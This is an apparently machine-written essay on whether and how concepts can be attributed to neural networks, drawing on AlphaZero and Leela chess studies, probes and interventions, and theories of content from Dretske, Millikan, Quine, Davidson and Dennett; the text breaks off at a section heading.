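# Attributing concepts to neural networks when their exact content is indeterminate

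## What it means to say that a network has a concept

Researchers often describe trained neural networks in psychological terms. They say that a chess network "understands" king safety, or that an image network "has the concept of" a dog. These statements are concept attributions, claims that a system has, represents or uses a certain concept. Many concept attributions are coarse, meaning that they name a concept but leave open exactly which property the network represents, which of its internal states represents that property, or both. Philosophers have long argued about similar claims concerning animals and speakers of unknown languages, and the same difficulties arise for networks. The difficulties are greatest for non-linguistic systems, such as game-playing and image networks, which neither receive nor produce natural language and so cannot be asked what they represent.

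### King safety in AlphaZero

DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, saved copies of its network at several points in training and had them play each other. They gave random samples of 100 games from each pairing to Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion. Kramnik thought the main difference between the copies from training steps 32,000 and 64,000 was their understanding of king safety in imbalanced positions. The earlier copy tended to underestimate its opponent's attacks and overestimate its own. Kramnik formed this opinion before he saw any of the team's measurements inside the network.

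A chess player will understand Kramnik's remark at once and could check it against the games, but it is unclear which property the later copy understood better, because the remark fits many properties about equally well. The chess engine Stockfish 8 computes a king safety score from the number and type of pieces that attack squares around the king, the strength of the king's shelter, the number of pawns nearby and a penalty for standing on a side of the board without pawns, among other things. McGrath and colleagues also wrote a much simpler measure that only counts the squares around the enemy king that a side attacks. A king behind an intact row of pawns, with a queen and a rook aimed at it, is well sheltered and heavily attacked, so two reasonable measures can give it different scores. McGrath and colleagues concede that their choice of Stockfish 8 as the standard is arbitrary, since other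 engines and other versions of Stockfish would score positions differently, and no grandmaster's judgement exactly matches the Stockfish score.

The remark also does not locate the concept inside the network. AlphaZero's network has 20 main layers, and each passes 16,384 numbers to the next. King safety might correspond to one of those numbers, to a pattern across thousands of them, or to different patterns in different layers.

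Philosophers distinguish the content of a representation from its vehicle. The content is what is represented, such as an object, a property or a state of affairs. The vehicle is the internal state that carries the content, such as a neuron or a circuit. On a map, the ink lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content. Williams (2024), in *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, points out that interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of networks, use the word "feature" for both. Sometimes a feature is a detector inside the network, and sometimes it is the floppy ear that the detector responds to. Researchers can ask about content, such as whether an image network represents dogs or merely fluffy-looking things, and separately about vehicles, such as whether it does so with single neurons, and in which layer.

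Identifying the part of a network that carries a concept, its vehicle, does not settle the concept's exact content, and the reverse is also true. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied Leela Chess Zero, an openly available program that learns in the same way as AlphaZero. They trained simplified stand-ins for the network's layers, picked out individual units in those stand-ins, and wrote a chess rule for what each unit seemed to detect. Two units in neighbouring layers received the same label, the squares a player's own bishop can reach, so this coarse content had at least two vehicles. For a unit labelled as detecting checkmate threats by the opponent's queen, the researchers knew the vehicle exactly but not its content. Only 67% of the unit's activations fitted their rule, and it was active in only 10% of the cases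 the rule covers. Lin and colleagues attribute the low coverage to rules that are coarser than what the units respond to.

Closing the gap on the side of content would take a theory of content, an account of what makes a state represent one thing rather than another. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) ask what makes a state represent cats, and not dogs or cat-shaped things. The answer might be its relation to inputs, outputs, training examples, or other internal states. Philosophers have defended versions of several of these answers but have not agreed on one.

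### Activations, probes and interventions

An activation is the number that one unit of a network takes on for a given input. The activations of a whole layer form a list, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each unit. A direction in this activation space is a pattern of change that raises some activations and lowers others in fixed proportions. Researchers look for directions because single units often respond to several unrelated things. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that a direction that seems to carry a concept may be only one of several structures in the network that carry it.

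A probe is a small model that researchers train to read a labelled property from a network's activations. McGrath and colleagues defined a concept as any function that assigns a number to a chess position, which let them label hundreds of thousands of positions by computer. For each layer, they looked for weights **w** and a constant *b* that brought the sum **w**·**z** + *b*, where **z** is the list of activations, as close as possible to the label. They scored the probe on positions it had not seen. A score of 1 means that the probe recovers the property perfectly, and a score of 0 means that it does no better than always guessing the average. A high score shows that information about the property can be read from the activations. However, McGrath and colleagues note that the network could contain something that merely correlates with the human concept, and a high score does not rule this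 out.

An intervention deliberately changes an internal state to see how the output changes. Researchers can set an activation to zero (ablation), replace it with its value from another input (patching), or push the activations along a direction (steering). *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) describes chess puzzles that Leela solves in its middle layers but gets wrong in its final output, apparently because the late layers favour safe play. When the researchers steered one late layer to give less weight to the opponent's threats, Leela solved 71.7% of such puzzles in a separate test set. So something along that direction affects Leela's choice of move. It is less clear whether "safety" is the right name for it. Sandmann and colleagues say they do not know how the network represents safety and use Stockfish's terms as stand-ins.

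Editing the chess position instead can change more than the intended property, because the properties of a position are linked. If a queen shields its own king from attack, for example, one cannot move the queen out of danger without exposing the king to check. Changing the activations directly avoids this problem, but it can put the network into a state that no real position would produce.

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, combines both kinds of evidence in a definition. Part U of a model represents a concept C if U becomes active on instances of C, and if removing or manipulating U eliminates or changes the role of C in the model's predictions. Freiesleben wrote the definition because he found machine-learning researchers vague about what they were claiming, and it improves on saying that a network "has the concept". But it assumes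 that someone has already specified C. If two concepts apply to exactly the same items in every test, U will pass the tests for both concepts.

### Five conditions that are easy to confuse

A label such as "king safety" can seem imprecise for quite different reasons, and what would help in one case is useless in another.

A network's concept may be general without being indeterminate. The concept *animal* covers dogs, herons and beetles, but its content is definite. If a state is active for all animals and nothing else, and represents exactly that category, then its exact content is *animal*, and it would be a mistake to ask which animal it stands for.

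The content of a network's concept may be vague, which means that it has borderline cases. "Tall", for example, picks out one property, but there is no particular height at which a person becomes tall. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) distinguishes vagueness from ambiguity, where a word has several distinct meanings, as "harmful" can mean physical, emotional or reputational harm. *Finding Fuzziness in Neural Network Models of Language Processing* (2021) recounts an experiment by the linguist William Labov that shows how common vagueness is. People who named drawings of vessels agreed about typical cups and bowls but disagreed about vessels that were too tall for a bowl and too wide for a cup. A network state could have vague content in the same way, and researchers could still know what that content is.

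Another possibility is ignorance, where the state has a determinate content, perhaps a precise one, that nobody has found. Leela's version of safety may be like this. In such cases, more or better experiments would identify the content.

Indeterminacy is different from ignorance. The content of a game-playing network's state is indeterminate when no fact settles it, so even someone who knew every training game, every activation and everything the network would do in any position could not say which of two contents the state has. A researcher who cannot decide between two candidates can have the same results whether she is missing a fact or there is no fact to find, which is why much of the philosophical argument concerns how to tell ignorance and indeterminacy apart.

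Finally, people may lack a word for a network's concept. For Barez and colleagues, a concept is any distinct, reusable unit of information that can be identified across contexts, whether or not it has a natural description in human terms. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) reports a concept in AlphaZero that the researchers could describe only by its links to familiar ones. It is associated positively with active rooks and negatively with king safety, and in the sample positions White advances the pawns that guard the king or leaves the king in the centre. The evidence suggests that a grandmaster who worked through examples did not learn the concept. Its content may still be entirely exact. The lack of a word may also be temporary, since on Freiesleben's definition a concept becomes a human one as soon as a single person can use it and communicate effectively about it.

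Several of these conditions can hold at once. The term "king safety" is certainly vague, and the content it is used to describe may also be undiscovered, not settled by any fact, or without a name.

### The ball-seeking network

In an invented example, a network steers a robot towards targets and away from distractors. In training, every target was a green ball and every distractor was a red cube. The network has an internal state, *s*, that is active whenever a target is in view. Someone who watches the robot says that the network "has the concept of its target". This is a coarse attribution. It has at least four candidate contents, meaning precise contents that fit the evidence for it: *green*, *ball-shaped*, *green and ball-shaped*, and *green or ball-shaped*.

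| Item | Green | Ball-shaped | Green and ball-shaped | Green or ball-shaped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Green ball (target in training) | applies | applies | applies | applies |
| Red cube (distractor in training) | does not apply | does not apply | does not apply | does not apply |
| Green cube (never in training) | applies | does not apply | does not apply | applies |
| Red ball (never in training) | does not apply | applies | does not apply | applies |

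The four candidates agree on the two training items and differ only on the other two, the green cube and the red ball. Training fixes the answer for two of the four items, so only 2 × 2 = 4 of the sixteen ways to sort them into two groups remain, and each candidate corresponds to one of these. The table does not list every possible content, because candidates can differ in meaning while agreeing on all four items. For example, *not red* has the same column as *green*, and *not a cube* has the same column as *ball-shaped*.

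The open question is which of these properties, if any one of them, *s* represents. This question doesn't arise from vagueness, because the green cube is clearly green and clearly not a ball.

The tools described above cannot distinguish the four candidates if researchers apply them only to the training items. A probe trained to detect green and a probe trained to detect balls would receive identical labels, and so would be the same probe. If researchers switched *s* off and the robot stopped approaching green balls, any of the four candidates would explain the result. The vehicle can also be indeterminate. If a second state in a later layer is active for exactly the same items, the remark about the network's concept of its target could refer to either state.

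### Five positions and three questions

Philosophers and researchers could take five views of *s*. The first is that *s* has a single exact content, determined by facts about its causes, training or use, which somebody may still find. The second is that *s* represents whatever the best overall interpretation of the system assigns to it, so if interpretations tie, there is nothing further to discover. W. V. Quine similarly thought that no evidence could decide whether a foreign word meant "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part". The third is that the coarse label is true of the whole range of candidates, because the attribution is true on every admissible way of making it precise (the idea behind supervaluation in logic). The fourth, a sceptical view, is that a system without language has nothing that could fix a content as fine as the ones our words express, so we learn nothing from the attribution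 about what the system represents. The fifth is that *s* carries a concept of the network's own, for which people have no word and which all four candidates translate poorly.

Three questions divide these positions, and experiments bear on each of them:

1. Do the network's training and its behaviour in new situations, such as a first encounter with a green cube, single out one content?
2. Do measurements inside the network, by probe or by intervention, single out one content or one state that carries it?
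3. Does a coarse attribution predict anything about a system without language that a plain record of its past behaviour would not?

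## The view that there is one exact content, still to be found

If an observer cannot say whether the ball-seeking network's concept of its target is *green* or *ball-shaped*, the reason may be that they don't know yet. People talked about water for thousands of years before chemists discovered that it is H₂O, and many philosophers accept that the word referred to H₂O all along. In the same way, facts about the network might give state *s* one exact content, and observers would use the coarse label "concept of its target" only because they had not yet discovered that content.

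Anyone who holds this view has to say which facts determine what a state *s* represents. These facts cannot include anyone's opinion on the matter, because an opinion is itself a state with content, so the explanation would be circular. Philosophers have looked instead to the information a state carries and the history that produced it.

### Information and error

Smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it. In 1981 the philosopher Fred Dretske used this relation to explain how mental states represent things. On his definition, as given in Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), a state carries the information that *p* if, in the right background conditions, the probability of *p* given the state is 1. Other philosophers require only that the state make *p* more probable. Both versions suit interpretability research, since a successful probe detects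 this relation between a state and *p*.

But a representation can be wrong, and information alone does not explain how. Wentworth and Petersen use a standard example in *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue between an alignment researcher and a philosopher. Someone looks out of the window at night, sees a cow and takes it for a horse. Suppose that her "horse" state has been active 100 times, 95 times at a horse and five times at a cow at night. Given the state, the probability of a horse is 0.95, so on Dretske's definition the state does not carry the information that a horse is there. The probability of "horse or cow at night" is 1. If the state represents what it carries information about, then it represents *horse or cow at night*, and she has made no mistake, because the animal is a cow at night. The looser definition has the same problem, because the state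 makes both descriptions more probable and the definition does not favour *horse*. Adding another "or" to the content would make any other error count as correct too. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem.

Dretske's answer was that a state's content depends on the information it carries at the end of the period in which the subject learns to use it, so later activations can be wrong. For a network, the obvious learning period is training. But if the training images happened to include no cows at night, it was only by luck that the state never responded to one, and it is hard to see why luck should make *horse* the content.

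Jerry Fodor tried to solve the problem without appealing to history. In Goldstein and Levinstein's example, both zebras and cleverly painted mules activate a person's concept of a zebra. The mules do so only because zebras do, whereas zebras would activate the concept even if painted mules did not. Fodor held that the concept represents the thing on which the other connections depend. This excludes cows from the content of the "horse" state, but it may exclude horses as well. If the state responds to a certain silhouette, then horses and cows at night both activate it because they have that silhouette, and the theory seems to make *horse-like silhouette* the content.

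### What a state is for

The most popular solution borrows the idea of a function from biology. On this account, which the philosopher Ruth Millikan did much to develop, a thing's function is whatever its predecessors did that explains why it still exists. The function of a heart is to pump blood, because pumping blood helped earlier animals survive and so explains why animals have hearts today. The thumping noise a heart makes is a by-product, since it doesn't help explain why animals have hearts.

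Something can have a function even when it fails to perform it. A stopped heart still has the function of pumping blood, which is why it counts as a failed heart. Suppose an animal has an internal state because earlier activations of it coincided with horses and helped the animal deal with them. According to teleosemantic theories, the state then has the function of being active when a horse is present. It therefore represents horses, and it malfunctions when a cow activates it at night. These theories treat misrepresentation as a kind of malfunction, so the state's content doesn't have to include cows.

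Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that this selection can happen within a single life as well as over generations, since learning can also preserve some states and discard others because of what they do. They also hold that a state represents something only if the rest of the system uses it for the information it carries. Otherwise every effect would represent its cause, and calling a state a representation would explain nothing about how animals or machines behave.

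A state with such a function can even be wrong most of the time. A prey animal loses little by fleeing from a rustle in the grass but may die if it ignores a predator. So a state whose function is to signal predators can be active mainly when there are none. Anyone who went only by correlations would conclude that it represents rustling grass.

### Fly, food or small dark moving thing

Teleosemantic theories agree that history fixes a state's content, but disagree about which content it fixes. Their standard test case is a frog that snaps its tongue at passing flies. A state in the frog's visual system triggers the snap, and the state is there because it helped earlier frogs to eat. It could represent a fly, food, or a small dark moving thing. In a pond these nearly always occur together, but which one the state represents determines when it is in error. When the frog snaps at an experimenter's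 lead pellet, the state is wrong if it means *food* and right if it means *small dark moving thing*. When the frog snaps at an edible beetle, the state is right if it means *food* and wrong if it means *fly*.

Karen Neander looked at what produces the state. As Goldstein and Levinstein report, she argued that a toad's perceptual states represent small, dark, moving objects because their function is to respond to such objects, and that they have this function because toads with such states caught more flies. On her view, the toad's eyes work properly when a pellet goes by, because they correctly detect a small, dark, moving object, even though it is inedible.

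Millikan looked at the parts of the frog that use the state, such as the tongue and the stomach. Snapping at small, dark, moving things helped frogs survive only when those things were nutritious. For Millikan, the state therefore represents food, and a frog that snaps at a pellet has misrepresented the pellet as food.

Nicholas Shea, in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), starts from the task that evolution or learning has shaped a system to perform. He then asks which relations between the system's internal states and the world explain how it performs that task. Because his account covers learning as well as evolution, it extends easily to trained networks.

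### Training as selection

Wentworth and Petersen think interpretability researchers face the disjunction problem without noticing it. To find a network's representation of horses, a researcher typically looks for a direction that is active when, and only when, horses are involved. But suppose the network removes noise from blurred pictures, and it turns a picture of a cow at night into a picture of a horse. The direction that represents horses will then be active for some cows. It will seem to the researcher to respond to a mixture of unrelated things, when in fact it has a single content and the network has made a mistake. Wentworth proposes studying what training optimised the direction to do, as well as what it does now. He presents this as one workable approach, not necessarily the right one.

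Lin and colleagues labelled a unit in Leela as detecting checkmate threats by the opponent's queen, but some of its activations did not fit their rule. The rule may be too coarse, but some of these activations could instead be Leela's own errors, where the state means exactly what the label says and is wrong about the position. The mismatch could also come from the simplified stand-in for the layer, as a commenter on Wentworth and Petersen's dialogue suggests for units that seem to detect cats but are also active for raccoons. The share of activations that don't fit the rule is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

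Training resembles natural selection in the way the theory needs. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that weight settings that reduce a network's errors persist, much as useful traits persist in a species. Mutations are random, whereas training pushes each weight in the direction that lowers the error. They do not think this difference matters, because in both cases there is a goal and therefore a distinction between success and failure.

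It is less obvious that a language model's goal involves the world outside the text. A model learns to predict the next word, and it predicts well if it continues a flat-earther's essay with more false claims about the earth. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that most chatbots go through further training in which people rate their answers, partly for truthfulness. Truth depends on how the world is, so this training preserves internal states that carry information about the world, and a false answer then counts as misrepresentation. The model's link to the world runs through what other people have written, but most people are linked to enriched uranium in the same way and can still think about it.

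Coelho Mollo and Millière make a more tentative argument about models that learn only to predict legal moves in a board game. Such a model may develop states that track the position on the board because doing so helps it predict the next move. The argument does not depend on human ratings or sentences about the game, so it is the one that extends most naturally to networks like AlphaZero.

A theory that relies on history has the odd consequence that two networks with identical weights can differ in what they represent. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an untrained network whose random starting weights happen to match those of a trained model. The two would give the same output for every input, and every probe and intervention would have the same result on both. Yet only the trained one would represent anything, because the other has no history to make some outputs successes and others failures.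 If that is right, a researcher who has the weights but no record of the training lacks part of what determines the content, however many measurements she takes.

One commenter on Wentworth and Petersen's dialogue would judge a state by the predictions it supports, without appealing to history. If the person at the window confidently expects to see a horse when she points a torch at the animal, but sees a cow, then she was wrong. If she expected brown fur or black and white patches with equal probability, then *horse or cow at night* may accurately describe what her state means. This test also covers mistakes that never affected anyone's survival, such as taking a comet for a star. Another commenter explained the content of beliefs by the observations they lead one to expect, and Wentworth replied that this was much closer to his own view.

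The test is attractive for game-playing networks because AlphaZero predicts who will win and researchers can check the prediction. However, a wrong prediction shows only that the network misjudged the position, not whether it misjudged the king's shelter, the number of attackers or something else. The test also relies on content that it does not explain, because an expectation of brown fur is itself a representation, and something has to make it about fur.

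### SmartCredit and "high risk"

In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) also think that content comes from outside the network, but they draw on the philosophy of language. They start with a short program that tests whether 5009 is prime by dividing it by every whole number from 2 to 5008. When the program prints that 5009 is prime, the computation explains why the output means that, because being prime means having no such divisor.

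They contrast this with an invented neural network called SmartCredit. It takes in about 100,000 numbers about a loan applicant, passes them through ten layers of 128 neurons and produces a credit score between 1 and 1,000. An applicant named Lucie receives 550, and her bank refuses her a mortgage. She asks what makes that number an assessment of her creditworthiness. The bank shows her the calculations, which do not help. The training history is more useful. SmartCredit's makers used millions of old cases, each scored by a human credit assessor, and adjusted the network until its scores came close to the assessors'. With different data, the same starting program could have learned to assess people's politics or their taste in films.

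Cappelen and Dever conclude that content depends on a system's environment and society, not on its computational details. This is a form of externalism, the view that what a person's words or thoughts are about depends partly on things outside that person. Hilary Putnam, who helped develop this view, admitted that he could not tell an elm from a beech. He still meant elms when he said "elm", because other people in his community could tell them apart. His example helps the case for one exact content by showing that content can be more exact than the distinctions the speaker can make.

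Cappelen and Dever start their account of the predicate "high risk" from Saul Kripke's account of names, on which a name refers to a particular person because a chain of uses leads back to when somebody first gave her the name. A similar chain would lead from SmartCredit's output back through the training data to assessors who judged how risky it was to lend to someone. The output "high risk" could then be false of a reliable borrower, as a human assessor's judgment could. They warn that existing externalist theories rely too heavily on things only humans do, and they try to restate those theories in more general terms.

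The example also shows how two historical theories can disagree. Suppose the old assessors unfairly gave low scores to people from certain districts. SmartCredit would then have done better in training by copying the unfair scores than by tracking real risk. A low score seems to mean *someone the assessors would have marked down* if content is whatever training selected for, but it means *high risk* if content passes down a chain from the assessors' own concept. When SmartCredit gives a low score to a reliable borrower from one of those districts, it is right on the first theory and wrong on the second.

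AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, so it had no human assessors to inherit a concept from, and nobody labelled positions for it as safe or unsafe for the king. Whatever fixes the content of its internal states must come from the rules of chess and what helped it win. Even in SmartCredit's case, inheritance applies more readily to the final score than to the numbers in the middle layers. When Lucie points to one of those numbers, the bank tells her that it means nothing on its own.

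### Sharp boundaries that nobody can find

Timothy Williamson takes a similar attitude to vagueness. In *Vagueness* (1994), he defends epistemicism, the view that vague words have sharp boundaries which we cannot know. On this view, there is an exact height at which a person becomes tall, and someone a fraction of a millimetre shorter is not tall. So every statement that somebody is tall is either true or false, and ordinary logic applies to vague words unchanged.

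Williamson also explains why nobody could find the boundary. Its location depends on how people use the word "tall", in a way too complicated to trace. Suppose someone guesses the boundary correctly. If people had used "tall" slightly differently, the boundary would have been elsewhere, and she would probably have made the same guess and been wrong. A true belief that could so easily have been false is not knowledge.

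Applied to AlphaZero, epistemicism would mean that there is an exact point at which a king stops being safe by the network's standard, even among positions a grandmaster would call borderline. But it would not settle whether the content is *green* or *ball-shaped*, because that question is not about borderline cases. It also doesn't imply that research will find the exact content, since on Williamson's view the boundary of "tall" will never be known.

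The explanation of our ignorance may not carry over to networks. Nobody can survey every use of "tall" by millions of speakers, but engineers can in principle record every training game and every weight. They would still need to know how these facts determine content, which is what the rival theories dispute.

### Whether selection leaves one candidate standing

The main objection to this approach is that selection may favour several candidates equally. In the ball-seeking robot's training, a state that responded to green would have earned the same rewards as a state that responded to balls. The same ambiguity arises for a game-playing agent trained only on levels where the coin is at the far end. It also arises for natural selection. One commenter on Wentworth and Petersen's dialogue supposes that none of our ancestors ever saw a cow at night. Evolution would then never have penalised anyone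 for taking such a cow for a horse, so it is unclear why a state that responds to both should count as a broken horse detector rather than a working detector of horses and night-time cows.

Defenders reply that two properties can always occur together even if only one has the relevant effect. A heart makes noise whenever it pumps, for example, but hearts evolved because they pump. The philosopher Elliott Sober described a toy in which balls fall through a series of ever smaller holes. If all the smallest balls are green, only green balls reach the bottom, but the toy selects them for their size, not their colour. The same reasoning can apply to *s*. If the connections from the robot's camera to *s* pass on information about colour but not shape, then greenness activated *s* throughout training, even though the balls were also round. Researchers could discover this, so the coarse label would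 reflect their ignorance of the exact content.

This is a good answer for the four candidates in the table, but it does not solve the frog's problem. The designers rewarded the robot for reaching whatever they had marked as a target. On Neander's view, content depends on what produces the state, so *s* represents *green*. On Millikan's view, it depends on what had to be there for the robot's approach to succeed, so *s* represents *target*. Suppose the designers now add a green cube and mark it as a distractor. If *s* is active at the cube, it is correct on Neander's view and mistaken on Millikan's.

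It is also doubtful that training gives each internal state a function of its own. Another commenter on the dialogue notes that a network with enough components in the right arrangement could recognise objects perfectly even if each component responded to a jumble, such as horses, cows at night, submarines and the back legs of tarantulas. Training would have selected the arrangement as a whole, so the network might represent horses although no single component does.

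The commenter who raised the cow at night suggests looking to future selection instead. If a friend says the animal was a cow, and the state then stops responding to cows, that correction could show that the earlier response was a malfunction. This approach works for a network still in training. But a network whose weights will never change again has no future selection, and it would be strange if its present content depended on whether someone later trains it further.

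Coelho Mollo and Millière think that traditional worries about determinate content are misguided. They regard theories of content as scientific theories, which should help to explain how a system behaves. They say a good theory for networks should distinguish content from mere correlation, explain how error is possible, identify the vehicles of content, and help predict the effects of interventions. This is a sensible standard, but two theories could both meet it and still assign different contents to the same state. Neander and Millikan can agree about everything that happens in the frog and happened to its ancestors, and still disagree about what its state represents. A defender of one exact content has to explain what makes one of them right, and further facts about frogs seem unlikely to settle this.

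## The view that content is whatever the best interpretation says

Interpretivists hold that a system has whatever beliefs, desires and representations the best overall interpretation attributes to it, and that an interpretation is good if it makes sense of the system's behaviour as a whole. Two interpretations can do this equally well and still assign different contents to the same state, so interpretivists would say that Neander and Millikan's dispute about the frog may have no right answer.

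### Rabbits and rabbit parts

The view grew out of W. V. Quine's work on translation. In 1960 Quine imagined a linguist among people whose language nobody has ever translated. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist tentatively translates this as "Lo, a rabbit". She tests the translation by asking "Gavagai?" when a rabbit is in view, and again when an owl is, and noting whether the speaker assents or dissents. She has no other evidence, because she doesn't yet know what he believes or what any of his other words mean.

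A second linguist translates the same sentence as "Lo, an undetached rabbit part", meaning a part still on the rabbit, such as an ear or a foot. A third prefers "Lo, a rabbit stage", a brief slice of a rabbit's life. Whenever a rabbit is in view, its parts and its present stage are too, so the speaker's answers fit all three translations.

The linguist could point to the rabbit's ear, then to its foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. A "yes" would seem to mean that the word refers to the whole animal. Quine replied that she would first have to translate "is the same as", and the speaker's phrase might mean "is part of the same rabbit as". "Yes" would then be the right answer even if "gavagai" refers to rabbit parts. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, Gareth Evans and Jerry Fodor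 developed stronger versions of this test, while Christopher Hookway and Mark Richard argued that a rival translator can always adjust some other part of the translation to match.

### Changing every referent at once

Quine had a more general argument that does not depend on rabbits. Reynolds, in *Proxy Functions and Inscrutability of Reference*, calls it Quine's favourite. A proxy function pairs each thing with exactly one thing, its proxy, so that no two things share a proxy and everything is the proxy of something. Suppose that someone is describing a chess position, and pair each square with its mirror image on the other side of the board, so that e4 goes with d4 and a1 goes with h1. Her language can now be reinterpreted in two steps:

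1. Every name of a square refers to that square's mirror image.
2. Every predicate applies to a square if it used to apply to the mirror image.

Suppose there is a knight on e4 and nothing on d4. On the ordinary interpretation, "e4 is occupied" is true. On the new one, the name "e4" refers to d4, and "is occupied" applies to any square whose mirror image has a piece on it. The mirror image of d4 is e4, which has a knight on it, so the sentence is still true.

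This works for any proxy function *f*. A name that referred to *x* now refers to *f*(*x*), and a predicate that applied to the things in a set *E* now applies to their proxies, the set *f*(*E*). Since no two things share a proxy, *f*(*x*) is in *f*(*E*) exactly when *x* is in *E*, so a sentence combining the name and the predicate keeps its truth value. The same reasoning covers relations, such as one square being next to another, and general statements, such as "some square is empty". Quine considered pairing each object with the rest of the universe, so that a rabbit's name would refer to everything except that rabbit.

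The argument from proxy functions needs a further premise, as Nimtz (2005) explains in *Reassessing Referential Indeterminacy*. Proxy functions show that people's use of language, described purely as behaviour, fits indefinitely many reference relations. The further premise, which Quine and Donald Davidson accepted, is that this use is all that determines reference. It follows that no fact determines what a word refers to. Anyone who thinks that reference depends on causes or history can reject the further premise, because rabbits cause people to say "rabbit" in a way that the rest of the universe does not.

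The argument also applies to a network's internal states. Suppose that a state in a chess network is active exactly when e4 is occupied. An interpreter could say that it represents e4 as occupied, or that it represents d4 as the mirror image of an occupied square. No probe or intervention could distinguish between the two descriptions. This indeterminacy is much more radical than the uncertainty about whether the ball-seeking robot's state *s* represents *green* or *ball-shaped*, since only *green* applies to a green cube.

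Demichelis (2024), in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, applies Quine's example to an image classifier that learned to label snowy scenes "wolf" because all the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow. The comparison helps up to a point, since the classifier and the linguist both have to learn what a word applies to from limited examples. But a picture of a wolf on grass would show whether the classifier responds to wolves or to snow, whereas seeing more rabbits would not help Quine's linguist.

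### Missing evidence and missing facts

Bostrom (1995), in *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy*, stresses that Quine's thesis is that there is no fact for the linguist to find. This is easily mistaken for the weaker claim that the linguist will never have enough evidence. Noam Chomsky objected that Quine had shown only the weaker claim. Any body of evidence fits more than one scientific theory, but nobody concludes that there are no facts about tables and trees, so Chomsky saw no reason to treat translation differently.

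Quine answered that translation remains open even after every physical question is settled. Suppose two translators accept the same complete theory of the physical world, theory A. Theory B makes the same predictions about observations but differs in the parts that go beyond observation. One translator says the foreign speaker believes A, and the other says he believes B. Both translations fit everything the speaker would say in any circumstances. The translators already agree on all the physical facts, and Quine thought nothing else could settle what the speaker means. Hartry Field drew the milder conclusion that a word can refer partially to several things at once.

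The reply assumes that the only physical facts relevant to meaning are facts about behaviour. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Kirk argued that this makes the second argument depend on the first. The existence of rival theories A and B shows that there is no right translation only if we already accept that facts about behaviour are the only facts about translation, and that they fit several translations. Other critics object that the argument also applies to everyone's own words, so that I would not determinately mean rabbits when I say "rabbit". Bostrom thinks that nobody has given a good argument for or against Quine's thesis, and that the degree of indeterminacy is probably not very high.

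### Charity and rationality

Davidson extended the problem from words to beliefs. If the speaker says "Gavagai" when a hare runs past, the word may cover both hares and rabbits, or he may have mistaken the hare for a rabbit. An interpreter cannot work out what he means without knowing what he believes, or the reverse. Davidson's solution was a principle of charity, under which the interpreter assumes that the speaker's beliefs are mostly true and consistent, and chooses meanings accordingly.

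David Lewis stated the problem more broadly in 1974. He imagined knowing all the physical facts about a man called Karl, including what happens in his brain, and having to work out what Karl believes, wants and means. Lewis's version of charity allows for reasonable mistakes. We should attribute to Karl the beliefs that someone with his evidence and upbringing ought to have, and then desires that would make his actions rational.

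These principles rule out many strange interpretations of the ball-seeking robot. One is that it wants to reach red cubes but mistakes every green ball for a red cube, and every red cube for something else. This interpretation fits the robot's movements, but it attributes constant error to the robot for no reason. Davidson himself thought that only creatures with a language have beliefs, so he would not have attributed beliefs to a robot without language.

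Charity does not help against proxy functions, however, because they preserve the truth value of every sentence and so give the speaker exactly as many true beliefs as before. Davidson accepted this and compared choosing between the remaining interpretations to choosing between Fahrenheit and Celsius, which use different numbers for the same temperatures. Lewis was less willing to accept ties. He thought that if somebody proved that two quite different interpretations of Karl perfectly satisfied every known constraint, this would only show that we had not yet found all the constraints.

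### The program that gets its queen out early

Daniel Dennett applied interpretivism to machines. It is usually far easier to predict what a chess computer will do by assuming that it wants to win, knows the rules and will choose a good move than by studying its circuits or code. Dennett called this approach the intentional stance. He thought that any system whose behaviour we can reliably and extensively predict in this way really has beliefs and desires.

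In *Brainstorms* (1978), Daniel Dennett recalls how the designer of one chess program criticised a rival program by saying that it thought it should get its queen out early. This was useful to know, because an opponent could usually count on chasing the queen around the board. But no line of the rival's code contained anything like "get the queen out early". The tendency came from many processes working together. For example, a rule that gave points for the number of available moves might have contributed, since a queen in the middle of the board has many.

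If Dennett is right, the designer's remark was true although no internal state had the content he attributed to the program. Someone who searched the code for a vehicle, found none, and concluded that the remark was false would have misunderstood it. Kramnik's remark that a later copy of AlphaZero understood king safety better could likewise be true because of how that copy plays. The designer's program must still have stored the queen's position somewhere, so the example shows that an attitude can lack a vehicle of its own, not that a system can have attitudes without any internal representations.

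The remark is also imprecise, since "early" could mean before move six, before the knights are out or before the king has castled. Some of these readings would predict the program's play better than others, and an interpretivist would reject the ones that did worse. If several did equally well in every possible game, there would be no fact about which one the program believed.

"Real Patterns" (Dennett 1991) argues that beliefs, on this view, are real patterns and not inventions of the interpreter. A pattern is real if it allows a description of the data that is shorter than a complete list. A picture of black and white stripes with a few stray dots contains a real pattern, because "stripes, except for these dots" takes less space than the colour of every dot. Anyone who failed to see the stripes would be missing something real. But two people can find different patterns in the same picture,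 one of them simpler but with more exceptions. Dennett thought that two interpreters might likewise attribute different beliefs to the same person and even make different predictions, each with some errors, and that no deeper fact would show which of them had found the person's real beliefs.

### Language models, apples and ELIZA

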